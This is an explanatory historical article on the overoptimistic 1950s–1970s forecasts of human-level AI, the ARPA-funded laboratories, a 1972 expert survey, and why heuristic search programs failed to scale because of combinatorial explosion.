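# The failed predictions of human-level AI in the 1960s and 1970s, and why theoretical computer scientists looked down on the field

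## What were artificial intelligence and theoretical computer science in the 1960s?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what people do with their minds, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of algorithms and of what machines can compute with a given amount of time and memory. Both took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, largely in the same few American universities. Between 1957 and about 1973, several founders of AI predicted that human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work an ordinary adult can, would arrive within a decade or a generation. It did not, and some funders withdrew, parts of the field lost standing, and some theorists came to regard AI as a subject without results.

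### The Dartmouth proposal

People called computers thinking machines before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. In his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains*, Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, counted a device made of two light bulbs, some relays and homemade paper-tape readers as a mechanical brain. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that the founders of AI were in one respect more cautious than Berkeley. They reserved the word "thinking" for activities that were hard to program, such as learning or forming concepts, and did not apply it to calculating payrolls or solving numerical equations.

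The name "artificial intelligence" came from John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College. He had been editing a volume of papers on machines and thought with Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon wanted a modest title, so they called it *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that he chose "artificial intelligence" for his next project, a summer workshop, because he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast".

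McCarthy and Shannon signed the proposal for the workshop with Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the four proposed a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. For the summer they promised a "significant advance" on one or more of these problems, which is much less than a thinking machine. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage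 of what we have".

In *AI prediction case study 1*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh examine the proposal as a forecast and conclude that it was mostly not reckless. The four proposers had real experience of computing, they broke the problem into sensible parts, and nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for calling the tasks infeasible. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh do criticize the proposers for giving no sign that some parts might turn out to be far harder than others.

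The workshop took place in the summer of 1956. McCarthy had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and got $7,500. Most participants came for short stretches that did not all overlap, they did no real joint work, and nobody wrote a report. By McCarthy's account, only Arthur Samuel of IBM and the team of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw brought results from running programs. Samuel's program learned to play checkers, and the team's program proved theorems in logic. McCarthy thought the name "artificial intelligence" mattered more than the workshop's science. When he and Minsky sought a laboratory two years later, they could use it to explain what the laboratory was for.

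### Symbols, search and heuristics

Newell and Simon's approach, which later writers call symbolic AI, became dominant. The programmer represents a problem in symbols, which may stand for a logical formula, a position on a chessboard or a term in algebra, and supplies explicit rules for turning one arrangement of symbols into another. Each rule that can be applied to the starting arrangement produces a new one, to which more rules can be applied, so the possibilities branch like a tree. The program solves the problem by finding a branch that reaches the goal.

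A program can search every branch of a small tree. In a 1990 interview with WGBH, Minsky described a puzzle of fitting a set of five-square pieces into a rectangle. People spend an hour on it and fail. A programmer at MIT wrote a short program that tried every arrangement and finished in a couple of minutes. Chess has too many positions for this method. A player typically has about 30 possible moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each, which makes 900 positions after one exchange, 810,000 after two and 729 million after three. Minsky estimated that a 1950s computer would have needed weeks or more to work through 729 million positions.

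So the program has to leave most of the tree unexplored. It chooses which parts to explore using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search toward likely answers without guaranteeing that it will find one. For example, around 1960 Minsky's student James Slagle wrote a program with roughly a hundred rules for symbolic integration, the first-year calculus exercise of finding a formula whose derivative is a given expression. One rule was to try replacing x with sin y when an expression contained 1 − x², because 1 − sin² y simplifies to cos² y. Others covered ordinary algebra. A dozen or so, which Minsky called "rules of fear", were for recognizing when an expression was getting too complicated and the program should try another approach. Minsky recalled that the program did about as well as an average student on the integration problems in an MIT exam.

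A heuristic by definition carries no guarantee, so it can discard the branch of the search tree that contains the answer. Its inventor usually had no proof of how often that would happen, only a record of the problems the program had solved.

Newell and Simon also wanted their programs, including the General Problem Solver, first run in 1957, to solve problems by the steps a person would take. A rival school thought imitating the brain's wiring was more promising than imitating its reasoning. Its best-known product was the perceptron, a trainable network of simple artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt promoted with money from the US Navy. This work drew more citations than symbolic work like Newell and Simon's into the early 1960s, but far fewer in the 1970s. Newell later said that its practitioners "ended up in electrical-engineering departments" while the AI people went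 to computer science. By the end of the 1960s, "AI" mostly meant symbolic work.

### The laboratories and their money

Four men founded the three leading American laboratories. Newell, a mathematician, and Simon, who had trained in political science and economics, worked in the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967. McCarthy and Minsky started the second laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957 or 1958; accounts differ. McCarthy told the historian William Aspray, in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), that he and Minsky had met Jerome Wiesner, the head of MIT's electronics laboratory, in a hallway and asked for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. Wiesner also offered them six graduate students, whom he had agreed to support but did not know what to do with. In 1962 McCarthy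 left for Stanford, where he said he "just sort of announced" a third laboratory and appointed himself director. The most important British centre was Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, which became known for building robots.

Early funding for AI was private or modest. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop, and the US Air Force and Navy supported small projects. IBM employed several of the field's pioneers until 1959, when it carried out what McCarthy called a "purge" of the subject. He had heard that the company thought clever machines were bad for its image. Funding became much larger after 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research agency of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing. ARPA funded Project MAC, a large programme at MIT for sharing one computer among many users. About a third of the project's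 budget of $2.3 million a year went to AI "with few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Minsky remembered the sum as a million dollars a year, and told the Academy of Achievement that the government had been "very loose then".

The first head of the ARPA office, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, knew the people he funded. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), by William Aspray and Arthur Norberg, he recalled having brought in both Minsky and McCarthy as consultants at his previous employer, the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. When McCarthy applied for money at Stanford, Licklider hesitated because the two had been too close. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers, but Licklider never did, and eventually gave him a small contract. Larger ones followed. The applicant wrote a detailed proposal,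 ARPA gave less than he had asked for, and the contract contained a very short statement of work. After that, McCarthy said, ARPA "never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it".

In a second column for the same magazine, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh describes how ARPA generally supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or a commitment to specific deliverables. This looks cosy by modern standards, but it was also very productive. The same office, working in the same way, paid for early computer graphics, time-sharing and the research that led to the Internet. Licklider also had a military reason for including AI, which he considered a key to advanced command and control systems.

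But this kind of arrangement depends on the sponsor's belief in the work. The AI laboratories could not justify their funding with a finished device, such as a radar set, or with the approval of peer reviewers, and they had no product that a company might buy. They also needed the largest computers available. McCarthy estimated that the machine he wanted for Stanford cost about as much as 30 years of one person's work. Haigh concludes that the health of the field depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was imminent.

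The leading laboratories may have had to do less selling in the 1960s than this suggests. McCarthy went to Washington as rarely as he could and liked to get his money "by mail order", as he put it. There is also little sign that he promised things he did not believe. In his first robotics proposal, he promised that within a couple of years a robot would assemble a Heathkit, a hobbyist's electronics kit with many wires to solder. Nobody had managed this by 1989, when he told the story and said, "One only recognizes the difficulties that one can immediately see." The laboratories' dependence on expectations did little harm while the men at ARPA shared them, but it became dangerous in the 1970s, when ARPA began to ask for results within a year or two.

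### Computer science and its theory

AI developed within computer science, a discipline that was itself still being put together. Stanford and Carnegie both established computer science departments in 1965, while MIT spread the subject over several laboratories. Haigh calls the first professors "intellectual immigrants" from mathematics, electrical engineering and the campus computer centres, where they could justify an interest in computers only as a service to other people's research. To teach computing for its own sake, they assembled courses from the material they had on writing compilers (programs that translate other programs into machine instructions), designing hardware and doing numerical calculations accurately. AI was among the most prestigious subjects in the new discipline.

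The theoretical branch had older roots in mathematical logic. Computability theory studies which problems a machine could solve if it had unlimited time. Its standard tool is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that follows a fixed table of rules and writes on an endless tape. Complexity theory studies how much work a solution takes. For a problem with 50 yes-or-no choices, trying every combination may take 2⁵⁰ attempts, about a million billion, whereas a method whose work grows only as the square of the number of choices needs about 2,500 steps. Complexity theorists try to prove which problems have methods of the second kind and which do not. Few people worked on this in the mid-1960s. MIT Technology Review's *How this Turing Award–winning researcher became a legendary academic advisor* (2023) places complexity theory in the "hinterlands" of computer science at that time. Stephen Cook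 formulated its central question, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, only in 1971.

Artificial intelligence and theoretical computer science shared some early questions. In the fourth item of the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues considered problems for which a machine can test any proposed answer. They wrote that one could try all possible answers in order, but that this is inefficient, and that saying exactly how inefficient requires "a theory of the complexity of functions". This is very close to the setting of Cook's question, which came sixteen years later.

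Minsky worked in both fields. MIT's *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky* lists, alongside his AI papers, a 1961 article in the *Annals of Mathematics* that settled a question the logician Emil Post had posed in 1922. Post had studied a game called "tag", in which a player repeatedly removes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end, depending on which symbol came first. Minsky proved that no general procedure can predict whether such a game will ever stop. He then looked for the smallest possible universal Turing machine, one that can imitate all the others, and found one with four symbols and seven states. In 1967 he published a textbook on the theory of such machines, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*.

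Minsky also trained Manuel Blum, one of the leading theorists. Blum came to MIT to learn how the brain works and joined the laboratory of Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural networks, where Minsky often dropped by to show off his machines. When Blum's interest turned to computability, he chose Minsky as his supervisor. He received his doctorate in mathematics in 1964, according to USENIX's biography *Manuel Blum*, and Minsky remembered him as his first graduate student. Blum's thesis dealt with computational complexity, and others soon built on his work. Nancy Lynch, for example, extended it in *Relativization of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1972), an ARPA-funded Project MAC report. At Stanford, McCarthy supported Donald Knuth and Robert Floyd, two major algorithms researchers, for their first year.

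Results in AI and theoretical computer science could be hard to tell apart. In 1968, a team building a robot called Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a method for finding routes. A* is closely related to an earlier algorithm by Edsger Dijkstra, who had no connection with AI.

The two groups differed more in their habits. A theorist's result was a proof, which a colleague could check line by line. Minsky recalled in his *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos* that "our strategy" in the early days of his laboratory had been to be unscholarly. He and his colleagues assumed their work was probably new and saw little need to review the literature or double-check anything.

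## What did the pioneers predict, and what became of each prediction?

Most of the dated predictions that people still quote came from four men. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four together in 1957, and Simon alone made a broader one in 1960. Marvin Minsky made two in the 1960s, and *Life* magazine attributed a third to him in 1970, which he denied making. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, wrote often about thinking machines and gave a new date every few years. All the deadlines have passed, and none of the predictions clearly came true on time, though a few came true decades late.

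Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, tracked down the original texts of many of these predictions. He concluded that the hype about human-level AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. Some of the best-known quotations look different in context, and one may be false.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
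|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | True by 2026 at the latest |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
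| Good, 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1979, or 1989 at the outside | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" (he died in 2016) | Had not happened by 2016 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines will take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
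| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so roughly the mid-1990s | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life*, 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied the quotation |

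### Chess, theorems, music and psychology

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet in Pittsburgh of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics and computers to help organisations run more efficiently. He had prepared the talk with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

Simon and Newell began with a limit of operations research, as the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) show. Its methods worked on "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with a known, practical calculation. Most executive decisions are different. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, "is searching for words, not numbers". Simon told his audience that heuristic programs had begun to solve problems of this kind too, and that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He warned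 that successful examples were still very few, but those he gave included the theorem-proving program he had written with Newell and Clifford Shaw, a program that learned to tell two characters apart, and a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

The most famous prediction was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game match in 1997. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player of the time who had read the articles about Newell, Simon and Shaw's own chess program, on which the prediction rested. He recalled that he "laughed, because I knew too much about chess".

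Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Mathematicians have used computers for parts of important proofs since the 1970s, so the exact date this prediction came true is debatable. It had certainly come true by October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

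The prediction about music is harder to judge. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". He mentioned that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in what he believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina, and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. No date for the prediction's fulfilment would satisfy everyone, because he did not say how many critics had to accept the music or how much value was considerable.

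The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Newell and Simon wrote theories like this themselves, and other psychologists who study reasoning and memory followed them, but most psychologists never did. The prediction depended on how psychologists chose to work, so better computers alone could not have made it come true.

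None of the four was a prediction of human-level AI by 1967. Simon did say that machines would eventually handle the same range of problems as the human mind had tackled, but he said only that this would happen in "a visible future". Muehlhauser reads the remark, together with the ten-year predictions, as optimism about the next few decades, though he notes that Simon gave no date for it.

### Simon on machines and jobs

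Three years later, in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing "any work that a man can do". People often quote this as the purest example of early hype. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would still operate earth-moving equipment, deal with customers face to face, and solve some kinds of problem for which nobody had a set procedure.

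Simon's reason for this was comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade. The economist Richard Langlois gives the example of an office where one person is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work, but especially at management. The two can still get more done if the colleague does all the secretarial work. Langlois (2002) argues in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon applied the same reasoning to people and machines.

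But this counts against Muehlhauser's reading, because people can have a comparative advantage at jobs that machines do better, so the list of remaining jobs does not weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. Simon himself separated the technical claim from the economic one, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". Elsewhere that year, according to Thomas Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, he expected the technical means to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years", and machines that matched the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within ten. Simon predicted that machines would be technically capable of doing everyone's job by 1980, and they were nowhere near it. It is unfair to quote him as predicting that everyone would be out of work by then.

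His predictions about which jobs would be hard to automate were much more accurate. Langlois found in 2002 that the paper's forecasts about work had held up "remarkably well". People still did the jobs that need judgment in unfamiliar situations, or eyes, hands and legs on rough ground. Langlois also predicted that building machines that each do one narrow task would continue to make economic sense, but the general-purpose AI models of the 2020s are evidence against this.

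### Good's receding dates

Good was more explicit about timing than Simon or Minsky, and he usually gave a margin of error. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. This estimate assumed that somebody would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He saw the huge number of neurons in the human cortex as an obstacle. But he thought electronic components might work a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers had an advantage because they can choose their designs intelligently, while evolution is wasteful and blind. He wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion"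 would then occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) predicted human-level AI in 1978, at a price of somewhere between $50 million and $5 billion. Its odd but interesting argument was that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form, so the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as intelligent as a baby would then cost many times more, and one as intelligent as a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that.

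He added that he might be wrong, and that machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. In that case, they would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but gifted people would find most of it uninspired. He bet that machines would surpass this level.

His next paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), became the best known. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, which is a higher standard than human-level AI. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected the machine within a few decades and suggested founding an association to deal with its dangers. Muehlhauser found that the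 specific estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

Good estimated in 1959 that the machine was 20 years away, in 1962 that it was 16 years away, and in 1970 that it was 24 years away. Over those 11 years, his predicted date moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

He was better at guessing what the machine would be like. In 1965 he expected a very large artificial neural network with many units working at once. Its teachers would train it partly by reward and punishment, and it would be good at ordinary language. Some of the engineering was fanciful, such as connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters. But the leading AI systems of the 2020s are far closer to this description than to the symbolic programs that Newell, Simon and Minsky were writing.

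### Minsky and *Life* magazine

Minsky's first prediction was mild. In 1961, aged 33, he said that he was very optimistic and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". No machine had done so when he died in January 2016, but because he had said only "may", his prediction was not strictly false. He went further in a panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, saying that an IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it.

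By 1967 Minsky had dropped the "may". He wrote near the beginning of his textbook on the theory of computation that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation is perhaps 25 or 30 years, so the deadline fell in the 1990s. At that time computers could beat the best chess players but could not hold a sensible conversation or reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. This is the strongest prediction we can be sure Minsky made, and its date was badly wrong.

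The most quoted prediction is much stronger. In November 1970, Brad Darrach's *Life* article about Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years (*Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach, 1970). The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within a few months it would teach itself to the level of a genius. Many of the other researchers Darrach asked thought Minsky's timetable a little wishful, and a common answer was "Give us 15 years."

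According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied having made the prediction as soon as he saw it in print, and he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up".

Other people at the time also accused Darrach of inventing things. His article opens with him following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour. The robot looks into room after room, finds a block on a platform, fetches a ramp and pushes the block off. Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that his team had been changing computer systems the whole time Darrach was there and had never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also complained that many quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote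 that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

All this is good evidence that Darrach was careless, and fairly good evidence that he made things up, but it does not prove that he made up this particular quotation. Minsky had an obvious reason to deny it, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky's later account of his 1970 beliefs is weak evidence too. In the 1997 interview he said he had shared the "realism" of John McCarthy, who supposedly used to say that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could find no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, or of Minsky agreeing with it before 1981, so Minsky may have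 been remembering an opinion from a later decade.

Minsky's 1967 textbook seems a better guide to his views than the quotation. It predicted AI within a generation, so he would have had to become much more optimistic by 1970 to expect it in as little as three years. Darrach's own article gives a reason to doubt that he had. It reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year project to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert explained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. The quotation probably misrepresents Minsky, and anyone who cites it as his prediction should mention his denial.

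### More cautious people

Some eminent people in computing never expected quick success. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Laboratories, described the limits of existing AI programs. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was "static" and rested partly on already obsolete practices. Pierce said he was not at all converted. Minsky then offered bets on how well a computer might eventually read handwriting, and Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

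Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal with Minsky and McCarthy, thought Pierce's position very sound, although he placed himself a little closer to the optimists. He said at the same event that the computers of the day worked very differently from the brain, and that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might need a new type of computer, which could take "very penetrating insights" to design. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought machines that were smarter than people and might take over were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser notes that Shannon's reputation in those years was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's, so people looking for an expert opinion could have found a cautious one.

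J. C. R. Licklider, who would soon fund much of American AI research through ARPA, did not commit to a date. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Until then, people and computers would have to think together. He expected this partnership to be useful for about 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500.

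McCarthy is less clearly one of the cautious. In 1977 he told a journalist that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The Einsteins had to come first, and he believed it would take "five to 500 years". This estimate is sensible, and so wide that it is hard to prove wrong. But he gave it after the early hopes had failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had worked in McCarthy's laboratory, later wrote that McCarthy founded it in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. At a conference in 2006 McCarthy said that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser guesses that in the early years McCarthy expected about as much as Simon and Minsky did.

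### The 1972 survey

These are still only the opinions of famous men. For a wider view there is one survey, which Donald Michie, the head of the Edinburgh laboratory, reported in the journal *Nature*. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gave the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. One question was when computing systems would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% only after more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

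In 1972, roughly three in four of these specialists did not expect human-level AI before 1992. The researchers who told Darrach they needed 15 years were a minority, even inside the field. The 27% who expected it by 1992 were wrong. In 2022, the middle group's deadline, language models could discuss almost any subject but could not do most of an ordinary adult's intellectual work. The respondents who chose more than 50 years were right, although some may have meant a century or never.

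AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* compares these answers with those from expert surveys about four decades later. The median respondent chose 50 years, which was not much shorter than the wait the later experts predicted. The poll also covers far more people than the well-known quotations do. A large collection of AI forecasts assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, contains only about a dozen other forecasts from before 1980.

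The poll is an imperfect guide to the whole period. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself, and he published little about the method. The answer choices were coarse, so someone who expected 35 years may have had to round up to 50. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how sure they were. Most importantly, by 1972 the respondents had watched fifteen years of slower progress than Simon and Newell had expected, and they might have answered quite differently in 1960.

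Other evidence from the time agrees with it. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked AI specialists when various AI products would arrive. They presented the paper at the field's own international conference, and opened its summary by stating that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

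But researchers also had reasons to sound cautious by then. In June 1972 ten prominent men from machine intelligence and related industries, including Michie, met at Lake Como to discuss the threats intelligent machines might pose to humanity. Participants claimed it was too early to speculate about the social effects of their research. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this was disingenuous and that they were partly worried about their funding.

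### Why experts were so unreliable

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested how well people forecast AI, using the institute's collection of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and the dates showed no sign of converging. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so the experts disagreed with one another about as much as the non-experts did. More than a third of all the forecasters placed AI 15 to 25 years after the moment of prediction. Forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern as those that were still open. Simon's 1960 forecast of twenty years falls within the 15-to-25-year range, as do three of Good's four estimates, counting from the year he made each one.

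This is limited evidence about the pioneers. When Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts made by individuals in this collection, just five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Most of the rest came from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s and from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The forecasts were also the ones that happened to be easy to find.

Armstrong and his co-authors have an explanation that does not depend on the sample. Research on expert judgment shows that experts do well when they make similar judgments repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters can do this, but someone forecasting human-level AI is judging a unique event and may wait decades to find out. The kind of work that remains also matters, because people can often estimate how long a project will take if it only needs more effort, but not if it needs a new idea.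 This was McCarthy's point about the Einsteins and the Manhattan Project.

Credentials did not help forecasters much either. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing when he wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He observed that AI researchers tended to have an early success, make grand claims and then run into unexpected difficulties. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way and that decent chess programs were a long way off. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient", and admit that by any reasonable standard the Dartmouth group should have been the more reliable forecasters. Muehlhauser also found Dreyfus largely right. He suspects that in the 1960s he might have believed the optimists after studying the field for less than 15 hours, but would have agreed with Shannon and Pierce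 after more than 40.

Machines eventually did what Simon and Newell predicted in chess and theorem proving, but later than they expected. The pioneers were also wrong about what success in chess would mean. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, and McCorduck later described how the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". Even if Deep Blue had appeared on schedule in 1967, it would only have been able to play chess.

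The pioneers made this mistake because they judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it was for them. Early computers could already do complicated mathematics that few people could manage, so it seemed reasonable that computers would soon understand English, which every child learns. Only later did researchers recognise that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse, which they now call Moravec's paradox.

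## Why did programs that solved small problems fail on large ones?

Optimists about AI in the 1950s and 1960s expected more work and larger machines to extend the early programs' abilities, step by step, to everything people do with their minds. This seemed reasonable because people need intelligence to prove theorems, play checkers or do calculus, and within a few years a handful of researchers had written programs that did each of these things at least a little. In their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described intelligence as a continuum, with existing programs at the low end. They asked whether there was any reason to suppose that machines would never reach the human level, and answered, "None whatever." The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), called this the baldest statement of a "dubious principle".

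The early record seemed to support the principle. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter of IBM, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. When Dreyfus checked in 1965, he found that no machine had done so.

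Researchers who extrapolated from small problems to large ones overlooked how quickly the amount of searching grows as problems get larger. They also overlooked how much of the thinking the programmers had done themselves before running the programs.

### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program has b choices at every step and a solution takes d steps. After one step there are b possible sequences. Each can continue in b ways, so there are b² sequences after two steps, b³ after three and bᵈ after d. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

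Small tests are misleading because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. A program that has ten choices per step and checks 1,000 sequences a second gets through every four-step sequence in ten seconds, but it needs 28 hours for eight steps and nearly 32 years for twelve. A program that looks fast and impressive in a demonstration on four-step problems can therefore be useless for problems three times as long.

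A faster computer helps much less than one might expect. The table compares two searches by a computer that checks 1,000 chess positions a second. In the first, it considers all of the roughly 30 legal moves in each position. In the second, it considers only the five that a heuristic picks as most promising.

| Moves ahead, counting both players | Positions with 30 choices | Time | Positions with 5 choices | Time |
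|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | 13.5 minutes | 625 | Under 1 second |
| 6 | 729 million | 8 days | 15,625 | 16 seconds |
| 8 | 656 billion | 21 years | 390,625 | 6.5 minutes |
| 12 | 530 million billion | 17 million years | 244 million | 3 days |

With all 30 choices, the computer can look four moves ahead in 13.5 minutes. A computer a thousand times as fast can check 810 million positions in that time, which is enough to look six moves ahead, one more for each player. In general, a machine that is k times as fast can search log k / log b steps further. For k = 1,000 and b = 30 this is almost exactly two, so making the computer another thousand times as fast adds only two more moves.

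The heuristic does much better because it makes b smaller. With five choices per step, the slow computer can look eight moves ahead in less than 13.5 minutes. Without the heuristic, it would have to be 810,000 times as fast to look that far in 13.5 minutes. But the search still grows exponentially with five choices per step, so it still becomes impractical when looking further ahead. Dreyfus complained that every chess heuristic known in 1965 either excluded some possibly good moves or left the risk of exponential growth.

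Breaking a problem into parts can save even more. With ten choices per step, a ten-step problem has 10 billion possible sequences. If we know one situation that the solution must pass through halfway, the program can do two five-step searches of 100,000 sequences each, which is 50,000 times less work. But it is difficult to identify that halfway situation.

The pioneers understood this arithmetic, which is why they wrote heuristic programs. But they wrongly expected heuristics that worked on small problems to keep working on large ones. Some of the small problems were too easy to test this. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in less than five minutes without using heuristics. In the 1970s James Lighthill made the combinatorial explosion a main argument of his report against AI, and complexity theorists found that many of the field's standard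 problems were NP-complete or harder, which left little hope of a clever method that would avoid the explosion.

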